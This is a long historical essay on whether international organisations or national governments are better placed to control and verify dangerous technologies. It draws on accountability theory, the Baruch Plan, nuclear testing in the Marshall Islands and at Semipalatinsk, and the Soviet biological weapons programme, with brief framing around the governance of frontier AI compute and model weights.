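# International Bodies or National Governments: Who Is Better Placed to Govern and Verify Dangerous Technologies

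## What is being compared, and how power is held to account

The international control of dangerous technology consists of the treaties, inspections, export rules and penalties that governments use to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from causing mass harm. It took its modern form after 1945, and is carried out by national governments and international organisations. National governments build the weapons, license the laboratories and factories, and watch their rivals through intelligence services. International organisations send inspectors and host negotiations. States create these organisations by treaty, and they have only the powers that states give them. The best known are the United Nations (UN) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna.

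Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has reopened an old argument about whether international bodies or national governments are better placed to govern and verify dangerous technologies. A controller would mainly want to watch compute (the chips and processing that train and run the models) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it). Some people want an international body to inspect these, or even to own them. Others would trust only a national government, and some fear that any global authority strong enough for the job could become a tyranny. All of them appeal to history, but often to different parts of it.

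### Making rules, checking them, and holding the power

"Control" can mean making rules, checking whether others keep them, or owning the technology and punishing rule-breakers. Nuclear control divides these tasks between states and international bodies. States negotiated the central rule, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. If the agency's 35-state board finds a breach, it reports to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions that bind every state. Reactors, enrichment plants and warheads remain under national control.

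A secret weapons programme can therefore survive because inspectors never find it, or because they find it and the Council cannot agree on what to do. Critics tend to blame the inspectorate in both cases, though only a missed programme is a failure of inspection. Praise for the inspectorate needs the same care, since decades of competent checking do not show that it could be trusted to own the technology it inspects.

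Most international organisations need a state's consent at each important step, but a supranational body can bind states or firms directly without it. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the main example in this field. Its founding treaty of 1957 allows the European Commission to put a company that breaks the nuclear accounting rules under outside administration for up to four months. The Security Council has a comparable power over states, but any of its five permanent members can veto its use.

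Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule, as when an inspector compares a declared list of chemical shells with the shells in the depot. The IAEA's verification system, called safeguards, uses accounting, cameras, seals and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A typical safeguard is a camera over a pond of spent reactor fuel. The agency's threshold is the "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might make a first bomb.

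Safeguards originally dealt mainly with what a state had declared. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, gives the IAEA more information and more access, including to undeclared places. An inspector can, for example, visit a workshop that is not on any list of nuclear sites and wipe the surfaces for traces of uranium. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member that suspects a violation can demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, at any site on another member's territory.

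States also verify without any international body. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other tools for watching another state's compliance from outside. American satellites counted Soviet missile silos this way under the arms agreements of 1972. In a party-on-party inspection, officials of one treaty member inspect another member directly, as American and Soviet officers did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The comparison therefore cannot be between international inspectors and national owners, because governments have done all three tasks. International organisations have helped to make rules and have done a good deal of checking, but have owned very little.

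### Who can punish an abuse of power

Whoever does these tasks holds power over others and can misuse it. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) provides the most useful framework for comparing this risk. It defines accountability as the recognised right of some actors to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it, and impose a sanction if they did not. Accountability works after the event, although the prospect of a sanction may deter misuse. Impeachment is therefore a form of accountability, while a presidential veto is a check because it blocks a law before it takes effect. Bombing a country for its misdeeds is neither, because it rests on force rather than an agreed right to judge.

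On the delegation view, the right to hold power to account belongs to those who entrusted it, as when a board judges its chief executive. On the participation view, it belongs to those whom the power affects. Elections in a democracy satisfy both views, since voters both confer power and live under it. Beyond the state, the two views give different answers. Grant and Keohane observe that a World Bank accountable to poor people would differ from one accountable to the US Treasury Secretary. No world electorate exists to reconcile the two views. In surveys from the 1990s that they cite, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. It is also unclear who would get a vote, since if being affected were enough, every buyer of petrol could claim a seat at the oil producers' cartel.

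Power can be delegated to an agent or to a trustee. An agent should do what the principal wants, while a trustee should perform the duties of an office faithfully, even against the wishes of those who conferred it, as a judge does when she rules against the government that appointed her. Suppose a powerful member state forces out a chief inspector over an unwelcome finding. Accountability has worked if inspectors are agents, but the member has corrupted the office if they are trustees.

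Grant and Keohane then list seven mechanisms that operate in world politics without a world electorate.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | What the power-wielder can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, or office | The executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
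| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | States withholding UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or liberty | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or custom | Lenders shunning a government in a financial crisis |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation from others | An independent marine body checking Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige and influence | The cost to American "soft power" of acting alone |

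Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability depend mainly on delegation. Market, peer and reputational pressure are forms of participation, because people with no formal authority over those in power can apply them.

Grant and Keohane conclude from this list that multilateral organisations are probably the most accountable power-wielders in world politics, contrary to much popular criticism. Member states appoint their heads, sit on their boards and fund them. A great power has no board overseeing it and doesn't depend on others for money, so outsiders can consistently hold it to account only through its peers and its reputation. When France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003, the United States went ahead and was largely immune from sanction. The main exception Grant and Keohane find is the World Trade Organization, where even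 strong states have accepted formal rulings on their conduct.

A democratic great power answers to its own voters, legislature and courts, often more strictly than any international body answers to anyone. That protects citizens but does little for foreigners whom the government's weapons endanger, and it may harm them if voters prefer to put the danger elsewhere. Great powers also have to bargain with other states whose help they need. Grant and Keohane count this as a constraint but not as accountability. The constraint weakens on any single issue as the state grows stronger.

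Scholars dispute whether peer pressure and reputation count as accountability. The legal scholar Richard Stewart would reserve the word for cases in which a specified party has a right to demand an account and impose a penalty. Keohane (2006), in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop*, replied that it is better to distinguish "specific" from "diffuse" accountability and place both on a scale according to how much the judging party can do by giving or withholding resources. Diffuse accountability, usually the weaker kind, can sometimes be the stronger. Tenured academics, he pointed out, fear the opinion of their peers more than they fear their supervisors. The choice of words changes little for a nuclear-armed state, because other governments can embarrass it but cannot dismiss its leaders or cut its budget.

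The ranking is based on who has which means of holding power to account, and is a weaker guide to how often they use them. The one scored comparison in the article, by the One World Trust in 2003, covered five multilateral organisations, six firms and seven non-governmental organisations. It found no significant difference between the three types, but did not score states. A year after the article appeared, Keohane (2006) took a noticeably less favourable view of supervision at the UN in *Accountability in World Politics*. He concluded from the scandals over the oil-for-food programme, through which Iraq sold oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine, that internal accountability there was often very weak. Most member states had little financial stake in an efficient secretariat, and many had an interest in finding jobs in it for their own nationals.

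The larger weakness of international organisations is their poor external accountability. Keohane uses this term for accountability to people who are affected by decisions but are not the decision-maker's own voters, members or funders, and he distinguishes it from internal accountability to those who delegated the power. In his account, international organisations are far too weak to be runaway bureaucracies; they answer to the governments whose support they need, but many of the poor people affected by their policies cannot hold them to account.

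Nearly twenty years later, this had only partly changed. Andonova (2025), in *The scope of accountability of international organisations*, notes that founding treaties still give supervisory authority only to member states, acting alone or through intergovernmental forums. She expects the organisations to answer most readily to the members with the money and political influence to punish them. Powerful members have sometimes used that influence on behalf of others, as when they backed the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which gave people affected by the Bank's projects a formal way to complain. But her article presents a theory with examples and does not test how often this happens.

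National courts mostly cannot hear claims against an international organisation or a foreign state, because both have legal immunity. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives the protection, and this immunity blocked a lawsuit by Haitians over a cholera epidemic. Andonova therefore marks legal accountability as "not directly applicable" to international organisations. Immunity prevents host governments from using their own courts to harass inspectors. But it also removes the only mechanism in the table that an injured outsider could use without first persuading a government to help.

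Tighter supervision can also make an organisation too cautious. In the seminar draft of their article, Grant and Keohane (2004) warned of "sins of omission", in which an organisation that must satisfy many masters may avoid bold action that would save lives. Their example was the World Bank, which, after fierce criticism of its big dams, would probably hesitate to build even a good one. An inspectorate is similarly tempted to hold back when an accusation would anger a member that pays a large share of its budget.

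### International bureaucracies with aims of their own

Grant and Keohane's ranking assumes that states can control the organisations they create. Barnett and Finnemore doubt this in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who saw that officials gain power over their political masters because they act in the name of impersonal rules and know more. International organisations gain independence in the same way. Their staff decide who counts as a refugee, or what counts as development, and governments then act on those categories. By the same reasoning, a nuclear inspectorate has power of its own when its experts decide how much missing plutonium is "significant".

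The qualities that give these bodies authority can also make them defeat their own purposes, which Barnett and Finnemore call pathology. Rules can displace the goals they were meant to serve. The UN came to treat elections as the mark of a successful mission, and in Bosnia elections ratified the ethnic division that outside powers had intervened to prevent. Officials may also apply a formula from one place to another where it does not fit. Many critics said the IMF did this in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, when it prescribed roughly the same austerity as it had in Latin America. The IMF later admitted that it had made matters worse. Small exceptions can also become routine. The UN refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only safely and by choice. Over the years it weighed that principle against other aims, and forced returns became more common.

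Two further mechanisms depend more on circumstances. First, an organisation may insulate itself from bad news. According to one observer, the UN arranged its conferences on the lessons of Somalia so that nothing damaging to its record could emerge. Second, an organisation's departments may work against each other. In Bosnia, the UN's commitment to neutrality conflicted with its duty to protect civilians, and contradictory policies followed.

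A rival explanation blames governments. Keohane suggested to Barnett and Finnemore that international organisations often pursue bad policies because they are weak and have no autonomy. Bosnia also fits that explanation, because states that disagree among themselves leave the organisation to choose between bad and awful options. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this sometimes happens. They claim only that bureaucratic culture makes failure more likely, and that finding the cause requires close study of each organisation. If member states cause the failures, a new inspectorate for dangerous technology under the same members will probably repeat them. If staff culture is the cause, clearer tasks, outside review and different recruitment might help.

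Barnett and Finnemore's argument also supports national governments less than it may seem to. They took the idea of exceptions becoming routine from Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was operated by NASA, a national agency under congressional oversight. Vague missions, weak feedback and a closed profession make such failures worse in any organization. An arms inspectorate usually has a narrower mission than a peacekeeping force, which should help it, but its feedback is poor because an inspector who misses a hidden plant may not find out for years. Barnett and Finnemore take their cases mainly from aid, finance, refugees and peacekeeping, so judging how well their theory fits inspectors requires looking at the history of inspections.

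### Why a count of abuses misleads

Adding up the abuses in that history would make states look much worse than international bodies, mainly because states are the ones that have held the weapons. Nine states today hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a world total of nearly 70,000 at the peak in the mid-1980s. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared some 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. No international organisation has ever owned a nuclear warhead. The IAEA owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, but this is reactor fuel and would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. Euratom has legal title to civil fissile material in its member states, but the firms and governments that hold the material keep the right to use it.

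The number of abuses depends on how often a holder misuses an opportunity and on how many opportunities it has. If it has had almost no opportunities, a clean record provides little evidence about its rate of misuse. Even a few real trials would leave that rate very uncertain. If three international bodies had each held a dangerous arsenal and none had abused it, and we treat the three as independent and alike, the chance of abuse for each body could still be as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

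Grant and Keohane argue that non-governmental organisations' lack of formal accountability leads to fewer serious abuses than a state's would, because such groups have no armies and little money. The lack of accountability matters more as they grow stronger. The same applies to inspectorates, and it also weakens the case for ranking international bodies favourably. States can discipline the IAEA because it depends on them for money and access. A body that owned the world's most dangerous technology might depend on them much less, so states could lose the means to discipline it.

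Other distortions make international organisations look worse. Their failures are easier to find, because many members receive their reports, while a government can hide a weapons programme for decades. Keohane thought that by 2006 the World Bank, the IMF and the World Trade Organization made decisions about as transparently as most governments, and he gave Soviet biological weapons as an example of what state secrecy had concealed. Inspectors also tend to get attention in the hardest cases, where a government is already under suspicion. And international bodies are often blamed for harm they allowed, whereas the worst harms on states' records are ones they caused. A fair comparison would match inspectors with intelligence services looking at the same country, or international owners with national ones where both exist, and would apply the same questions to every case.

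1. What powers did the body hold? An inspectorate with no right to enter a building has not failed to search it.
2. Which violations did it find, and which did it miss? False alarms belong in the count, since a wrong accusation can help to start a war.
3. What harm did it do itself, and what harm did it allow when it had the means to prevent it?
4. Who could sanction it, and did they? A right that no one dares to use offers little protection.
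5. What redress followed for the people harmed? Dismissing an official punishes the organisation but pays for no one's medical care, so an apology, compensation and a change of practice each need separate notice.

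## The Baruch Plan and nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the technology. Seventeen days later American forces exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The United Nations never put the proposal into effect, and the tests continued for twelve years. We can therefore compare a detailed design for an international owner of nuclear technology with the actual conduct of a national one.

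### The case against inspection alone

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power utility. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, started from the idea most people then had in mind, that nations would renounce the bomb and international inspectors would check that they kept their word. After seven weeks, all five consultants rejected that idea.

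Their objection began with the technology. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same mines, plants and skills, so an inspector in a lawful plant has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product. No single checkpoint between the mine and the weapon was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch all of them. One plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, including where a country's scientists were working. They would also need to know at least as much as the operators, or they could miss a factory built on an unfamiliar principle.

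The consultants thought the human obstacles were worse. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's work for signs of bad faith. Foreign inspectors asking questions in mines and factories would cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere, and sooner or later some government would obstruct or bribe them. As long as rival nations ran the dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others of preparing a bomb and so have a reason to start one in secret. Barnard and colleagues still regarded inspection as vital, but argued that it could work only if something else first reduced how much there was to inspect.

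They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, refineries, uranium separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. National governments and private firms would do the rest under licence from the Authority, including most research, medical isotope work and running the safer kinds of reactor.

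Ownership would also change what counted as a violation. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove its purpose, as they would if nations could mine for peaceful purposes. In the chapter Atomic Archive publishes as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants compared the opening of such a mine to a red light. They thought a secret bomb programme would need too many forbidden installations for any government to hide them all. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

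This reasoning depended on a clear distinction between safe and dangerous work, which was harder to draw than the consultants believed. They expected the Authority to supply national reactors with "denatured" uranium and plutonium that no one could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible. Without it, the Authority would have had to take over much more of the industry, or inspectors would have had to guard nationally owned reactors after all. The IAEA, whose powers grew in later decades, has roughly followed the second arrangement.

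Barnard and colleagues also considered what would happen if the Authority collapsed or a government seized its property. A UN guard could do little against the host country's army. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. This would also put bomb-making plants within reach of more countries. They suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee an American agency. They left the details to a future charter, so the plan only roughly explains who could punish the Authority.

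### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American proposal. Baruch kept the idea of an international owner, although Zaidi and Dafoe find that he left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was punishment for violations. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the UN commission on 14 June that the treaty should penalise possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work or running a dangerous project without its licence. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that enforcement had to be fast because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months.

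Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Governments would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Two committees would then study the exchange of scientific information and the means of enforcing the ban. Gromyko told reporters that the veto should remain "in any circumstances".

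| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The UN, with no veto | States under their own laws, and the Security Council with its veto |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months, before controls exist |

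The dispute over the veto took up much of the debate, though it probably mattered less than the two governments made it seem. Delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power that built a bomb would have been the threat of war, which no voting rule could supply or remove. The clause did give the Soviet Union a respectable legal reason to reject the plan, since Moscow could present itself as the defender of the UN Charter.

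The order of disarmament and controls was a harder problem. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once the control system was operating, whereas Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone had agreed on controls. Each proposal would have left the other side exposed in the meantime. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, traces American caution to Acheson's committee. Vannevar Bush, a science administrator on the committee, argued that the United States had demobilised so quickly that the bomb was now its main source of military power, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

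Soviet officials had their own reason to fear the first stage, in which the Authority would survey uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn, losing little.

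On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the matter back for further study. By May 1948 the commission had declared an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve its reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

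### Whether either offer was serious

The consultants who designed the Authority almost certainly believed in it, but historians disagree about whether Baruch did. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch deliberately designed an "obvious propaganda ploy", but they also suggest the less cynical motives of wanting to be more than a messenger for other people's ideas, to protect private business and to limit the American loss if the Soviet Union cheated. Truman's commitment was limited. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, he refused any agreement that would remove American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 his administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda.

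The evidence about Stalin is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Cables examined by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020) show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN debate closely in the autumn of 1946. After a Soviet scientist warned that their position looked like opposition to any verification, Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. In December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote. These were real concessions, so Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* goes slightly too far in calling the talks "a debate in name only". Holloway nevertheless doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko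 said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to cause it. A tactful American negotiator or a softer clause on the veto would probably have changed little. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed military secrets that the Soviet Union thought it needed to survive. The failure is good evidence that rivals will resist handing a decisive weapon to an international owner, but it doesn't show how such an owner would behave. This distinction also matters for proposals to share ownership of AI, since *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers on AI tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's defeat.

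### The tests and the Trusteeship Council

The United States meanwhile needed a place to test nuclear weapons, and in March 1946 the navy moved the 167 people of Bikini to another atoll, Rongerik, where they came close to starving. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests at Bikini, Enewetak and nearby, with a combined yield of about 108 megatons, roughly 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

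All but two of these tests took place while the United States governed the islands on behalf of the UN. It had captured them from Japan in the war, and in 1947 it became their administrator under a trusteeship agreement with the Security Council. The agreement obliged the United States to protect the inhabitants' health and guard them against the loss of their land. It also allowed the United States to have military bases there and to limit UN visits and reports in any area it closed for security reasons. The United States closed Enewetak that same year.

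The worst accident was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers had expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would react. Fallout drifted east over the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. On Rongelap it fell as a white powder that children played in, and many people developed burns and lost their hair. The navy had moved the Rongelap islanders away in 1946 as a precaution against much smaller bombs, but it did not move them before Bravo. It evacuated 28 American servicemen from a nearby weather station the day after the explosion, and the people of Rongelap a day later. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

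American doctors began to study the islanders within days. The government let the people of Rongelap return in 1957, although their atoll was still contaminated, and most of those who had been under ten in 1954 later developed thyroid tumours or nodules. The community left again in 1985 on a Greenpeace ship because it no longer trusted official assurances. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout from all the tests would eventually cause about 170 additional cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese alive during the testing. That figure doesn't account for the loss of whole atolls, which is one of the islanders' main complaints.

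In April 1954 Marshallese leaders petitioned the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories, for an immediate end to the tests. If the United States judged further tests absolutely necessary, they wanted it to move people out of danger beforehand, teach them how to protect themselves and pay for what they lost. The leaders wrote of the Marshallese, "Take away their land and their spirits go also."

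The Council answered in July, expressing regret, noting American assurances and urging prompt action on claims for damage. The Soviet delegation pressed for an end to testing in the territory, and India questioned whether the tests were legal, but the majority adopted neither position. The Council's resolution asked the United States to take precautions if it considered further tests necessary for world peace and security. The Council gave a similar answer to a second petition in 1956. Fifty of the 67 tests took place after the 1954 resolution.

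UN oversight of the Marshall Islands was weak by design. The islands belonged to the only one of eleven trust territories that the UN classed as a "strategic area", which gave final authority to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The Trusteeship Council could receive petitions and make recommendations, but it could not order a halt to nuclear testing. States that administered trust territories, including the United States, held half its seats and had little wish to strengthen outside control over their own territories. The UN also could not change the trusteeship agreement without American consent. Baruch had told the UN that a veto must never protect a government that misused atomic energy. Within a year, the United States had accepted a trusteeship in which its veto protected its nuclear tests.

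The distribution of power explains most of this case, though one could blame the Council's staff and procedures, in line with Barnett and Finnemore's theory of bureaucratic failure. The Council knew of the harm within weeks and had received a clear request. Its majority still chose to recommend safer testing, and the member governments are responsible for that choice. Pressure from outside the trusteeship had more effect. Bravo and the death of the Japanese sailor turned fallout into a worldwide political issue, and testing in the Marshalls stopped in 1958, shortly before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a joint moratorium. This was public reputational accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, although it worked slowly and the great powers still decided the terms.

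### Compensation for islanders and for Americans

The Marshall Islands became self-governing in 1979 and signed a Compact of Free Association with the United States, which took effect in 1986. The United States accepted responsibility for damage from the tests and provided a $150 million trust fund. In return, the Marshallese government agreed that this settled all past, present and future claims, and lawsuits in American courts ended. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands would decide who should receive compensation and how much.

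The fund was far too small to cover the tribunal's awards. Between 2000 and 2007 the tribunal awarded the people of Enewetak, Bikini, Utrik and Rongelap more than $2.2 billion for the loss of their land, the cost of cleaning it and the hardship they suffered. It could pay less than $4 million of this, or less than 0.2 per cent. It also awarded about $96 million for personal injuries and paid roughly three-quarters of that before the money ran out.

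The awards are a disputed measure of what the United States owes. The tribunal based clean-up costs on a strict American environmental standard, and the US government disputed its methods. American officials also point to more than $600 million that the United States has spent on compensation, health care, clean-up and resettlement in the affected communities. But the islanders have had no independent forum to settle the disagreement. They asked Congress in 2000 to add to the fund because circumstances had changed, and the administration of George W. Bush advised against it. When the people of Bikini sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the settlement left it without jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A renewed Compact in 2024 included about $700 million for a trust fund that can help with the effects of the tests, among other needs, but it did not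 reopen the settlement.

In 2012, long after the trusteeship had ended, Calin Georgescu, the UN special rapporteur on hazardous substances, found that the tests had caused near-irreversible contamination and displaced people indefinitely. He called on the United States to fund the tribunal's awards in full and to consider a presidential apology. The UN human rights office reported in 2024 that the effects on health, land and culture persisted and that Marshallese people still lacked information about what had happened to them. These findings give the islanders official support, but no UN body can compel the United States to pay.

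Americans harmed by their government's nuclear work also waited decades for a response, but they had better means of getting one. In 1994, after press reports about secret experiments, President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. It obtained classified records and identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. In the most notorious, doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, usually without their knowledge. The committee reported in October 1995, and Clinton apologised the same day. The government later paid $4.8 million to settle claims by twelve people who had been injected, or by their families.

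The committee also looked at the Marshall Islands. It found no evidence that officials had exposed the Rongelap islanders on purpose, a suspicion that many Marshallese still hold. But it found that doctors had not clearly separated treating the islanders from studying them, and it recommended a review of whether people on other atolls should join the medical programme. Although the inquiry was about the treatment of Americans, it opened records that foreigners could use. It did not give them a right to payment.

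The courts helped people who lived downwind of the Nevada test site no more than they helped the people of Bikini. A group of these downwind residents won at trial in 1984 but lost on appeal because the government had immunity for its policy decisions. Congress then passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which included an apology and fixed payments for listed diseases, without requiring claimants to prove that radiation had caused their illness. By the time the law lapsed in 2024, the government had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the main payment to $100,000. It also extended the law to New Mexico residents who lived downwind of the first atomic test in 1945, and to communities in Missouri and elsewhere near waste from the wartime bomb project.

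The two funds were treated differently when they ran out of money, and that difference is more revealing than the size of the payments. The tribunal had modelled its injury scheme on the 1990 law, so an islander and a Utah resident could hold rather similar claims. In 2000 the American fund ran out, and the Justice Department sent successful claimants letters promising payment later. Members of Congress from the western states objected, and Congress provided the money within about a year. It did not do the same for the tribunal. Relief followed political influence even among Americans. The 2025 law left out Guam, whose residents are US citizens but have no voting member of Congress.

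### A closed state's test site

The Soviet Union exploded 456 nuclear devices between 1949 and 1989 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, more than 100 of them above ground. It tested its first bomb there without evacuating nearby villages, and fallout from a 1956 test caused radiation sickness in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. The following year the authorities opened a clinic to monitor the effects, disguised it as a centre for brucellosis, a livestock disease, and kept its findings secret. The people nearby were Soviet citizens, but they had no free press, independent courts or contested elections through which to object. Opposition formed quickly once censorship weakened. In February 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests on television after a leak of radioactive gas, and the movement that followed helped end testing that year. The Kazakh leader Nursultan Nazarbayev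 closed the site in August 1991. Kazakhstan, which has borne most of the cost of the harm Moscow caused, passed a compensation law the next year, but inflation soon made many of the payments almost worthless.

The Marshallese could not vote for the American government, but they lived under an open system that published medical studies, allowed lawsuits for a time and eventually released many of its records. The Kazakhs belonged to the state that was testing on their land, yet they could learn almost nothing about the tests. Accountability within the United States gave the Marshallese mainly information and payments, and Congress was free to limit the payments. The islanders could also complain to the UN while the tests were still going on, which no one at Semipalatinsk could do, but the United States kept the power to refuse their requests.

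## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspectors

The secrecy that hid the harm at Semipalatinsk also hid the largest biological weapons programme any country has built. The Soviet Union ran it for nearly two decades in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Governments had chosen not to create an international inspectorate for the treaty, so the case is a test of how much national governments could find out by themselves and how much inspectors might have added.

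### A ban that depends on purpose

President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before there was a treaty against such weapons. Britain, which had also abandoned its programme, proposed a ban. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, negotiators had until then always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971, then settled the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined.

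Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Nor may they have weapons or equipment for using germs or toxins in war. A laboratory can therefore lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the treaty sets no fixed limit on the amount. Whether the work is legal depends on what the laboratory intends to do with the anthrax.

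The convention has no inspectorate, whereas the later treaty on chemical weapons has a permanent one. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but the reports are not legally binding. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate the alleged use of biological weapons. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) points out that such an investigation requires the consent of the state under investigation. The Secretary-General's power also does not cover factories that have made weapons if those weapons have not been used.

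### Biopreparat

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, using germs found in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) finds that the leadership decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. Scientists had their own reasons to want one, since Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and a military purpose was a good way to get money for the new methods. Expansion began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

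Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military microbiology sites and nearly 50 research institutes and production plants working under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. One branch of the programme, code-named Ferment, developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, developed weapons against livestock and crops.

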